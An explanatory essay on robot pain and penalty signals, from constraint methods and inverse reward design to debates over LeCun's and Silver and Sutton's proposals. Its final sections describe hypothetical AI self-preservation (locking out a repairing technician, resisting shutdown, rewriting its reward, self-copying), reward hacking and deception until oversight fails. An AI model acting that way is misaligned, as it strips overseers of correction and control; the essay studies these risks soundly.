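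Unlike a fixed penalty, the rule can get a beginner to try again after it has stopped moving. In the cup example, the clumsy beginner's bumps soon push the weight past 2.7, the point at which staying put becomes its best option. A robot that stays put has no bumps, so the weight falls until a trip looks worthwhile again. Under a fixed penalty of 5, the robot would have no new reason to move. The rule only works if the limit is above zero, since otherwise the weight never falls. It works best if the robot predicts reward and cost separately, because a lower weight then changes its choices at once.

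*ECO* (2026) applied the rule to a walking humanoid, with its energy use limited to 60 joules. The weight started at 0, and the researchers tried step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Energy use settled in all three cases, though with a small step size the robot used more energy at first because the weight took longer to rise. The designer still had to choose the 60-joule limit, but a hundredfold change in the step size made little difference to the outcome.

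Other recent work avoids fixed weights. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts a walking robot's penalty weights during training. An earlier reward for walking subtracts one term for effort and another labelled "pain". *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recasts that problem with constraints that apply at every moment.

### Eleven limits for seven robots

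The most thorough test on legged robots comes from Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They avoided the multiplier rule because such methods can be unstable and sensitive to settings such as the starting weight. Instead, they added a term to the return for each constraint:

log(limit − cost) / t

The logarithm drops steeply as the cost approaches the limit. For small changes in cost, the term acts like a penalty with a weight of 1 / (t × remaining gap). If t is 100, the weight is 0.1 when the gap is 0.1, and 10 when the gap is 0.001. The limit therefore has almost no effect on training while the robot's cost stays well below it.

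An untrained robot breaks many limits. When its cost exceeds a limit, the limit minus the cost is negative, so the logarithm is undefined. Kim and colleagues therefore begin with temporary limits slightly above the robot's current costs and tighten them as it improves, like a curriculum paced to the robot's progress.

They trained six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms, with three reward terms and eleven constraints. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one on torque, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03. They also adjusted some limits to suit each robot's size and shape, but the torque and joint-speed limits could come straight from the robot's description file.

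Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with one of the robots, Raibo. On average, its joints exceeded their permitted angles 0.7 percent of the time, their speed limits 0.1 percent and their torque limits 0.2 percent. The maximum allowed for each was 2.5 percent. In simulation, the robot still met every limit after they doubled the weight on torque or on smooth movement. With ordinary penalties, changing one weight changes the relative influence of all the others.

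The results still depended on the steepness setting, t. With t at 10, Raibo's joint-angle cost in simulation was 0.004, well below the limit of 0.025, so the robot moved more conservatively than the designers required. With t at 1,000, its unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

A limit on how often something happens also doesn't account for how bad it is. Kim and colleagues allowed parts other than the feet to touch the ground in up to 2.5 percent of time steps, or 90 seconds in an hour. A light scrape and a crash that cracks the casing count the same if they last equally long. For pain signals, a designer would need a separate limit on severe blows, which are rare enough that their frequency is hard to measure.

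### Taking away future reward

*CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", makes the price of a violation depend on what the robot stands to earn. For each constraint, the program calculates

δ = p × (size of violation / largest recent violation)

and multiplies all reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ, using the largest δ if the robot breaks several limits at once. The designer chooses p, the largest share of future reward that one violation can take away.

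Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the largest recent violation is 1, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, so a skilled robot with an expected return of 100 loses 12.5, while a beginner with an expected return of 8 loses 1. As the robot improves and its worst violations shrink, a 0.5 newton-metre violation takes away a larger share of its expected return.

The researchers tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot that should keep its joint torques below 3 newton-metres. In simulation on flat ground, the method reached a total reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. An earlier constraint method reached 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time.

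The designer still has to decide how strict each constraint should be. During training, the researchers kept p at 1 for knee or body collisions and for foot forces above 50 newtons, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 for most other constraints. When they set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing and earned a reward of 0, because it broke some limit almost constantly at the start and so had no future reward to learn from.

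Even the successful version was still slightly prone to the inaction trap. On the real robot, it climbed stairs head-on in every attempt but sideways in only 42.5 percent, and it often did not start climbing. The researchers then made the task a constraint too, so that failing to follow the commanded speed also reduced future reward. Sideways success doubled to 85 percent, but the robot exceeded the torque limit 1.8 percent of the time, up from 0.3 percent. If standing still breaks no limit, a robot can satisfy all its safety constraints without doing the task. Setting a minimum standard for the task removes that option but sacrifices some safety.

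A designer can rule out a few kinds of harm altogether by restricting the robot's actions. Kiemel and Kröger, whose penalties failed to stop a simulated arm from exceeding its joint limits, also built those limits into the arm's available actions. Before each step, their program calculates the range of accelerations that are safe now and still leave a safe choice later. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program maps onto that range. The arm broke no position or speed limits in 1,000 movements and averaged 91 percent of its top speed, compared with 51 percent under the gradual penalty. This works because the program can calculate a joint's motion exactly, but it can't do the same for a collision with a table leg that the robot hasn't detected.

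### A weight the user can turn

A household robot may need to be quick in the afternoon and quiet at night, and no single limit or weight suits both. In *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025) describe MUTE, a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go1 with a "quiet factor" β that the user can set anywhere between 0 and 1. Its reward is

β × quiet-step reward + (1 − 0.2β) × speed reward + other terms

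When β is 0, the quiet-step part disappears. When β is 1, it counts in full and the speed reward keeps 80 percent of its value. During training, the program draws a new random β each time it resets a simulated robot, and the policy receives β as an input. One policy therefore learns the whole range of gaits, and the user can switch between them without retraining.

The quiet-step part mainly penalises the squared speed of a descending foot, which is much the same proxy for noise as aibo's. A neural network estimates how close each foot is to landing, and the penalty for a given speed grows by a factor of 2.7 between lift-off and contact. This reduces a problem with Olaf's noise penalty, which was as strong in mid-air as near landing.

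They measured noise on wood, carpet and tiles at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second. The table gives averages over the three floors, in decibels adjusted for human hearing. DreamWaQ is an earlier learned controller.

| Controller | Mean noise | Peak noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's built-in controller | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| DreamWaQ | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| MUTE, quiet factor 0 | 68.9 | 76.5 |
| MUTE, quiet factor 1 | 64.8 | 73.0 |

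Cao and colleagues report an average reduction of about 8 decibels, which matches the gap between DreamWaQ and the quietest setting. But turning the quiet factor from 0 to 1 accounts for only about 4 of those decibels. The rest of the reduction is already present at 0, where the reward contains no penalty for foot speed, so it must come from other differences between the controllers.

The quiet setting also made the robot follow speed commands less closely, and a slower robot is usually quieter. But in a separate test on wood, MUTE at a factor of 1 was still the quietest controller when the researchers compared them at the same actual speed.

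The designer still chose the foot-speed weights and the 0.2 in the formula by hand, and these determine how quiet "1" is. An adjustable weight works well for noise because the people in the room can judge the noise themselves. It works less well for damage, since an impatient user could turn the penalty down and not find out for months that the joints were wearing out.

### Learning what counts as pain

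All these methods still require the designer to list the harms. In *Should Robots Feel Pain?*, Richardson, Sur and Ben Amor argue that nobody can program every harmful state in advance. They propose two test tasks for a robot: reaching past a rotating bar and dodging flying balls. In the first, they rule out hard-coded rewards such as "if torque exceeds a threshold, pain = 1".

Richardson (2018), in *Pain-Inspired Intrinsic Reward For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a learned signal for the second task. It treats a sudden, unexplained change in the robot's own motion as a sign of harm:

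1. A small simulated robot makes 200,000 random moves where nothing can hit it. A neural network learns to predict its next position, orientation and speed.
2. During the task, the network makes 64 slightly different predictions at each step, with some of its units switched off at random. Their spread indicates how uncertain it is.
3. The program compares the average prediction with what happened and allows for the spread.
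4. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the program subtracts a scaled version of it from the reward.

A ball that hits the robot pushes it off its predicted course, so the method detects a hit without a contact sensor. In 150 simulated runs, the signal gave no false alarms and missed 10 runs in which a ball hit the robot. The lack of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds, because Richardson had set the threshold just high enough to eliminate them in the evaluation runs. He also chose the network that missed the fewest hits out of 18.

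A second network learned from the signal to predict collisions from video, and its predictions were right on about 91 percent of frames. With one ball, a simple rule solved the task by moving the robot aside when a collision seemed likely.

Richardson then used the signal as a penalty in reinforcement learning, with eight balls in the air. The best policies did better than five simple strategies, such as moving at random, but only about as well as a sixth strategy. He considers the task unsolved and suspects it may be too hard in its current form, so the result is weak evidence about whether the signal is a good reward.

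The signal can also be wrong where a bumper would not be. Richardson warns that a network trained on flat ground could miss many collisions on sand. False alarms seem at least as likely, because wheels slip on sand and the robot's motion no longer matches the predictions. Each slip would then bring a penalty, and the robot would learn to avoid sand. Curiosity methods reward this kind of prediction error, so combining them with this penalty would reward and punish the robot for the same event.

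Predictable harm may never trigger the penalty. A neck motor that warms by a degree every few seconds behaves as expected until it fails. If the prediction network kept learning during use, it could also learn to predict a daily blow, and the penalty for that blow would fade while the damage continued. The designer can prevent this by freezing the network, but then it can't adapt to sand.

The designer still chooses the threshold, the size of the penalty and the conditions that count as safe for the first 200,000 moves. Richardson set the threshold using the simulator's record of true collisions, which a real robot would not have.

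### Treating the penalty as a clue

A penalty can also be right for the situations the designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. Its designer prefers that it travel on dirt and sets the reward accordingly. The robot later comes to a patch of lava, which the designer never considered. The reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives into the lava.

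Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards and is unrelated to MUTE's quiet factor. The robot estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this reward under each of many possible true rewards.

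Some invented numbers show why the method is confident about grass but not about lava. Suppose a training map has a path of 8 steps around some grass and one of 6 steps across two squares of it, and each step costs 1. The designer could write a reward that sends the robot around or one that sends it across. If each grass square truly costs 5, the path around is worth −8 and the path across −16. With β at 0.5, the designer would choose "around" with a probability of 98 percent. If grass is harmless, the values are −8 and −6, and the probability falls to 27 percent. Starting from even odds, a robot that finds the "around" reward concludes that grass is harmful with a probability of

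0.98 / (0.98 + 0.27) ≈ 0.79

The training map contains no lava, so a lava penalty would not have changed any behaviour there. The designer was equally likely to write this reward whether or not lava is harmful, so the probability that lava is harmful stays at 50%.

The robot then plans cautiously. Suppose it can go straight through two squares of lava or around them:

| Route | Return if lava is harmless | Return if each lava square costs 10 |
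|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 8 | −12 |
| Around | 6 | 6 |

A robot that picks the route with the best worst case goes around, and gives up 2 if lava turns out to be harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in four versions of a small grid world called Lavaland. In two of them, the robot had no label for lava and had to work from raw sensor features. They report that the method substantially outperformed a robot that took the reward literally. In another example, two sensors that always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, where one registered a target and the other registered grass. The literal robot drove to those squares because its reward relied on one sensor, while the robot using the method went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method could help a robot with a pain signal in the same way if, say, its bumper and motor-current sensor began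 to disagree.

### When doubt becomes excess caution

The robot makes the same calculation for wet leaves as for lava, because the designer didn't consider leaves either, and it goes around them. If leaves cover every route, staying put has the best worst-case return, 0, so the robot doesn't move and is in an inaction trap again.

Experience may not correct this, because a robot that crosses the leaves learns that it can cross them, but not whether its designer objects. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a remedy in which the robot asks a person about situations where it is very uncertain. Someone then has to be available to answer, and a robot that asks about every new floor would soon annoy them.

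Another remedy is to give the robot more evidence from the start about what the designer wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. If one environment contained wet leaves, the robot would learn how to treat them, but the designer has to think of including that environment.

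The method also assumes that the written reward works where the designer tested it, as does *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Many of the trained people in the grid-world experiment by Booth and colleagues failed to write such a reward. A lower β allows for such mistakes, but it also makes the written reward weaker evidence overall, so a cautious planner avoids more. Besides β, the designer has to choose the range of possible true rewards, their starting probabilities and how cautious the planner should be.

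### Which failure each method addresses

| Method | Problem it addresses | Problem it can leave or create |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on cost | A weight that gives more or less harm than the designer wants | Rare severe harm hidden in an average; refusal to act |
| Weight set by the user | One weight for rooms with different needs | A user who accepts damage they can't see |
| Learned pain signal | Harm that nobody wrote a penalty for | Fear of unfamiliar surroundings; no signal for predictable harm |
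| Inverse reward design | A penalty that doesn't fit new situations | Avoidance of anything the designer didn't consider |

A limit or an adjustable weight doesn't help if the sensor doesn't detect the harm. Under a limit of 2 registered bumps an hour, the Roomba with only a front bumper could still back into furniture. It would register no bumps, so the multiplier rule would lower the weight to 0. Richardson's signal might detect these collisions, because a robot that backs into a table leg stops even though its network predicted that it would keep moving.

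## Would hard-wired pain signals make a more capable AI safe?

Some researchers want to build much more capable AI systems around signals like these. The best-known plan comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches a machine that plans its actions to keep its own "discomfort" low.

### LeCun's fixed cost and learned critic

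Part of the discomfort comes from what LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, a set of formulas that designers write and that learning never changes. For a robot, he suggests measuring overloads from outside forces, dangerous heat or electricity, excessive power use and a low battery. He also suggests drives that have nothing to do with damage, such as curiosity, a liking for human company and a dislike of human pain. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the formulas look familiar:

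total cost = intrinsic cost + critic's cost

intrinsic cost = u₁ × IC₁ + u₂ × IC₂ + …

Each IC is one built-in measurement, and each u is the weight on that measurement. The critic's cost is also a weighted sum, but its terms are learned.

To train the critic, the machine stores past situations in a memory together with their intrinsic costs. The critic predicts from a stored situation the intrinsic cost that followed a little later, and training reduces its squared error. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and the critic's predictions to fear.

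So far this resembles the robots that learn from penalties. The main difference is the world model, a learned simulator of the machine's surroundings, which the machine uses to plan:

1. It proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the situations that would follow.
3. The cost module adds up the costs of those situations.
4. The machine adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the last two steps until it finds a cheap plan.
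5. It carries out the first action or two, then plans again.

A machine like this could avoid even the first blow because it can predict it, unlike a robot that learns only from penalties. LeCun's example is a self-driving car, which may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, whereas a human learner can predict the skid.

Suppose a kitchen robot plans three steps ahead and, for simplicity, adds the critic's prediction only at the last step. Reaching across a stove carries an effort penalty of 0.1 per step and ends with the arm just above a hot ring, where the critic predicts a further penalty of 4. Walking around carries a penalty of 0.5 per step and leads to no further penalty. The totals are 4.3 and 1.5, so the robot walks around. If the critic predicted 1 instead of 4, reaching across would total 1.3 and the robot would start to reach. The heat formula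 is the same in both cases, so beyond the three steps the robot simulates, its safety depends on the critic.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But only the individual measurements are immutable in his design. Another module, the configurator, weights them to suit the task, and it could make the machine ignore heat by setting that weight to 0. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and doesn't specify how it would break a task into subgoals. His design therefore leaves the decision of how to weigh pain against work, which robot designers find hard, to a module that nobody has designed yet.

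LeCun describes the work as a position paper, and it contains no experiment with the complete machine. In slides from a talk the following year, LeCun (2023) kept the division between cost and critic and called the approach "objective-driven AI".

### Rewards that can change

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, also want AI to learn from measurements of the world, but they would let the reward function change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. They argue that human experts now often judge an AI's action before anyone has seen its consequences, so the AI can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

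They propose "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the environment. The many possible signals they list include exam results, energy consumption, profit and "pleasure/pain". Their only example of pain is a user reporting how bad a headache is, so that an assistant can recommend better medication. This is very different from a force sensor in a fingertip, because the pain is someone else's and the agent receives only a report of it.

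In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network chooses and combines the signals to fit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The combination then changes according to how satisfied the user is. Silver and Sutton argue that people can often correct a misaligned reward this way, by trial and error. In the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the AI's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

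LeCun hopes to keep the machine safe by ruling out changes to its basic drives, while Silver and Sutton hope to do so by allowing them. Fixing the formula for those drives prevents it from drifting, but also prevents anyone from repairing it during the machine's lifetime. If the reward is adjustable, anyone who can influence the feedback can manipulate it, including the agent.

### Pain as a reason to resist people

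Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give this kind of AI safe motives, has replied to both proposals. He agrees that powerful AI may well be built this way. But in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that some of the built-in costs in LeCun's design work against LeCun's stated goal of AI that people can control and steer.

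An AI that avoids pain has a reason to gain control over its situation if it works out that people might cause it pain or fail to prevent it. A penalty for a low battery has the same effect, since people might decide not to recharge the AI. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goals from being changed.

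As an invented example, suppose a technician repairs a robot on one day in ten, and each repair sets off pain sensors that give a penalty of 5. The expected penalty is 0.5 a day. If the effort of locking the workshop door carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot does best by locking it, and doubling the weight on pain makes it willing to put more effort into a better lock. A robot vacuum can't come up with such a plan, but a machine with a good model of people could. The technician could disable the sensors before each repair, though the robot would still have a reason to guard against everyone else.

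Byrnes doubts that two easy fixes would work. The first is to leave out pain, hunger and curiosity, but a capable learner may need curiosity, and even a harmless aim such as designing a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to seek control. The second is to treat the AI well. Humans who feel pain and hunger but lack social drives don't reliably return kindness, though they may cooperate for as long as it benefits them. Byrnes argues that an AI would need a separate motive to care about people, and he thinks nobody knows how to program one.

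### Can a designer write a formula for kindness?

LeCun describes his suggestions about human company, praise and pain in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain. A neural network learns to reproduce a weighted average of the scores, and the designers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

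Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and drips heroin into them until they deliriously thank it. The scores for joy, praise and company could all be 10, and the score for pain 0. He argues that the design gives no strong reason to expect the AI to behave differently, though he doesn't claim it would necessarily do this.

He sees two problems. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the machine has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose the critic is right about 999 plans out of 1,000 but gives one disastrous plan the best score. A machine that picked plans at random would choose the disastrous one once in a thousand times, while a machine that compared all 1,000 would choose it every time.

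A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design would read the machine's internal summary of the situation rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the scoring problem but not remove it, and asked how an immutable formula could keep reading a summary whose meaning shifts as the machine learns. Ordinary pain signals largely avoid this difficulty if the formula reads the sensor directly, because ten newtons on a fingertip are still ten newtons after a year of learning. But such a simple formula doesn't measure how other people are doing.

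### A wrong aim from a correct reward

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so an agent could earn the reward by aiming for either the coin or the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

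A pain signal can leave the same ambiguity. For example, a warehouse robot might take 100 hard knocks in training, all in crowded aisles, and receive the right penalty each time. The rules "avoid hard contact" and "avoid people" would fit those penalties equally well. If the robot learns to avoid people, it will keep away from a worker who needs help lifting a box, and it may be careless around shelves when no one is nearby.

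The robot would at least be penalised for hitting the shelf, and the critic would improve. Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his reply to Silver and Sutton, that this correction comes too late for some plans. A system that plans ahead relies on its critic's estimates because the reward arrives only after a plan is carried out. If the critic gives a high score to a plan to copy the system to another computer, or to rewrite the reward function, a penalty afterwards may have no effect.

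His example of a learned aim overruling a built-in reward is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would rate the drug highly. Some people with alcoholism go further and take disulfiram, a medicine, to make drinking unrewarding. We admire this because we take the person's side, but a programmer who relied on a built-in signal to control an AI would not want the AI to be able to overrule that signal.

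### Answers from the proposal's side

LeCun's plan can include guardrails, such as a limit on arm speed near people. Meta AI's summary of the plan, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints in the intrinsic cost, along with damage. Byrnes expects a capable planner to find the nearest harmful plan that the constraints don't cover. The robot results suggest that whether constraints work depends on what the designer can calculate. Kiemel and Kröger's simulated arm never broke its position or speed limits because the program worked out in advance which movements were safe, but nobody can do that for the effects of an arbitrary plan on other people.

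Another answer is to penalize unfamiliar plans, so that the planner keeps to plans that the critic can judge reliably. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to severely limit the machine's ability to learn and invent. The cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* has the same weakness on a small scale, since it avoids wet leaves as well as lava because both are unfamiliar.

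The machine could also change more slowly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to LeCun's architecture in response to Byrnes, and its author argued in the comments under Byrnes's essay that the world model should learn slowly enough for people and their checking tools to keep up, changing little over any five-year period. That might preserve the meaning of the fixed cost, but it gives up much of what makes the machine attractive, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to speed it up.

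Inspecting the critic may be the most useful answer. Byrnes notes that if engineers could interpret a trained critic well enough, they could compare the machine's motives directly with what they wanted, and the built-in cost wouldn't have to be perfect. Huang and colleagues' separate critic for impact allowed something like this for a robot hand, whose position is a short list of joint angles. Interpreting a critic's score for a plan to run a company would be harder, because engineers would need to know how the machine represents the company.

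Silver and Sutton can answer that users will adjust the reward when something goes wrong. In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a paperclip-making system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset them, though he adds that an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes replies that the system could raise its reward by forcing people to send happy signals. If it earned reward for steps counted by a fitness tracker, it could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker.

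Byrnes also argues against letting feedback choose the mixture of signals. Suppose the reward combines 100 measurements, and feedback sets their weights. If every possible set of weights leads a powerful AI to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the premise that every set is dangerous. For a fitness assistant that can only send messages, many sets of weights are harmless, and adjusting them is useful. Byrnes's examples involve an AI that can overpower or drug its user, so his conclusion applies to AIs at least that capable.

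### How far a fixed signal reaches

Much of the disagreement is about whether designers can write signals that still measure the right thing in situations they didn't foresee. The robot evidence is most encouraging for harms that can be measured the same way in every situation. A motor's temperature limit is the same on stairs as on flat ground, for example, and heat penalties kept Olaf's neck and the Go2's legs from overheating on the real machines. The evidence is least encouraging where no sensor or formula covered the harm, as with the back of the Roomba and the waist of Bora's humanoid.

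Those gaps were small and easy to describe because a robot's body has a known number of joints and surfaces. The harms possible from a system that can write software, spend money and persuade people can't be listed in the same way. Robot results therefore support a modest version of the proposal, in which fixed signals protect the machine's own hardware, but they give little reason to think similar signals could protect people.

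In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that misspecified rewards will become a serious problem again in future systems because designers write reward functions in code, which is far less expressive than ordinary language. He doesn't apply this to today's language models. He thinks they inherit most of their behaviour from human writing, so a chatbot's apparent kindness is some real evidence that it is kind, while an agent trained mainly on rewards could seem kind only because it is rewarded for seeming kind.

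### Whether learned avoidance keeps its meaning

LeCun's plan also requires the critic to keep predicting real harm as the machine becomes more capable. Existing systems already both overestimate and underestimate harm. Huang and colleagues' robot hand avoided even gentle presses, and Lipton and colleagues' agents forgot real dangers.

It is hard to extrapolate from these cases. In most walking robots, the critic shapes the policy during training and is not used afterward. LeCun's machine would consult its critic every time it planned, so its search for plans with low predicted penalties could exploit any error in the critic. That is a reason to expect more trouble than robots have had. But his machine could also use its world model to predict whether an action it had learned to avoid would do harm. In the case of the hand, an accurate enough model might have predicted that a soft press was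 safe.

There is less evidence about what happens as agents become more capable. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, but those rewards were wrong from the start, so the result doesn't show how a critic's predictions change with capability when the reward is correct. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it was playing a video game and had no pain signal.

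### Whether mistakes show up in time

Byrnes accepts that today's engineers can usually fix a bad reward. They train the agent, watch it, switch it off if it does something unwanted, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Bora fixed his simulated humanoid this way.

Byrnes expects the method to fail once a system plans well enough to treat the engineer as an obstacle. A system that foresees being switched off for bad behaviour has a reason to behave well until switching it off no longer works. He adds that earlier warning signs may not help, because developers would train away the visible misbehaviour and conclude they had solved the problem.

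A reader who commented on his essay leaned towards the more hopeful view that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, and would then have the tools for safety as well. Silver and Sutton also expect the pace of the physical world to slow AI progress. A new drug still needs lengthy trials, however quickly an AI designs it. These delays would give people more time to notice a mistake, provided the system wasn't hiding it.

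The long record of repaired robots doesn't settle this. The humanoid with the twisted waist had no model of Bora, so the fact that he corrected it easily doesn't show how a system would respond if it knew about its engineers and could predict their actions. The sudden drops in true score that Pan and colleagues saw in their simulations suggest that a stronger system may behave badly even when a weaker one behaved well. But they could see each drop because they had the true score to compare with the reward. Byrnes fears a system whose developers have no such score and which has a reason to keep them from finding one. He argues from what good planners do, and these robot experiments don't test that argument.
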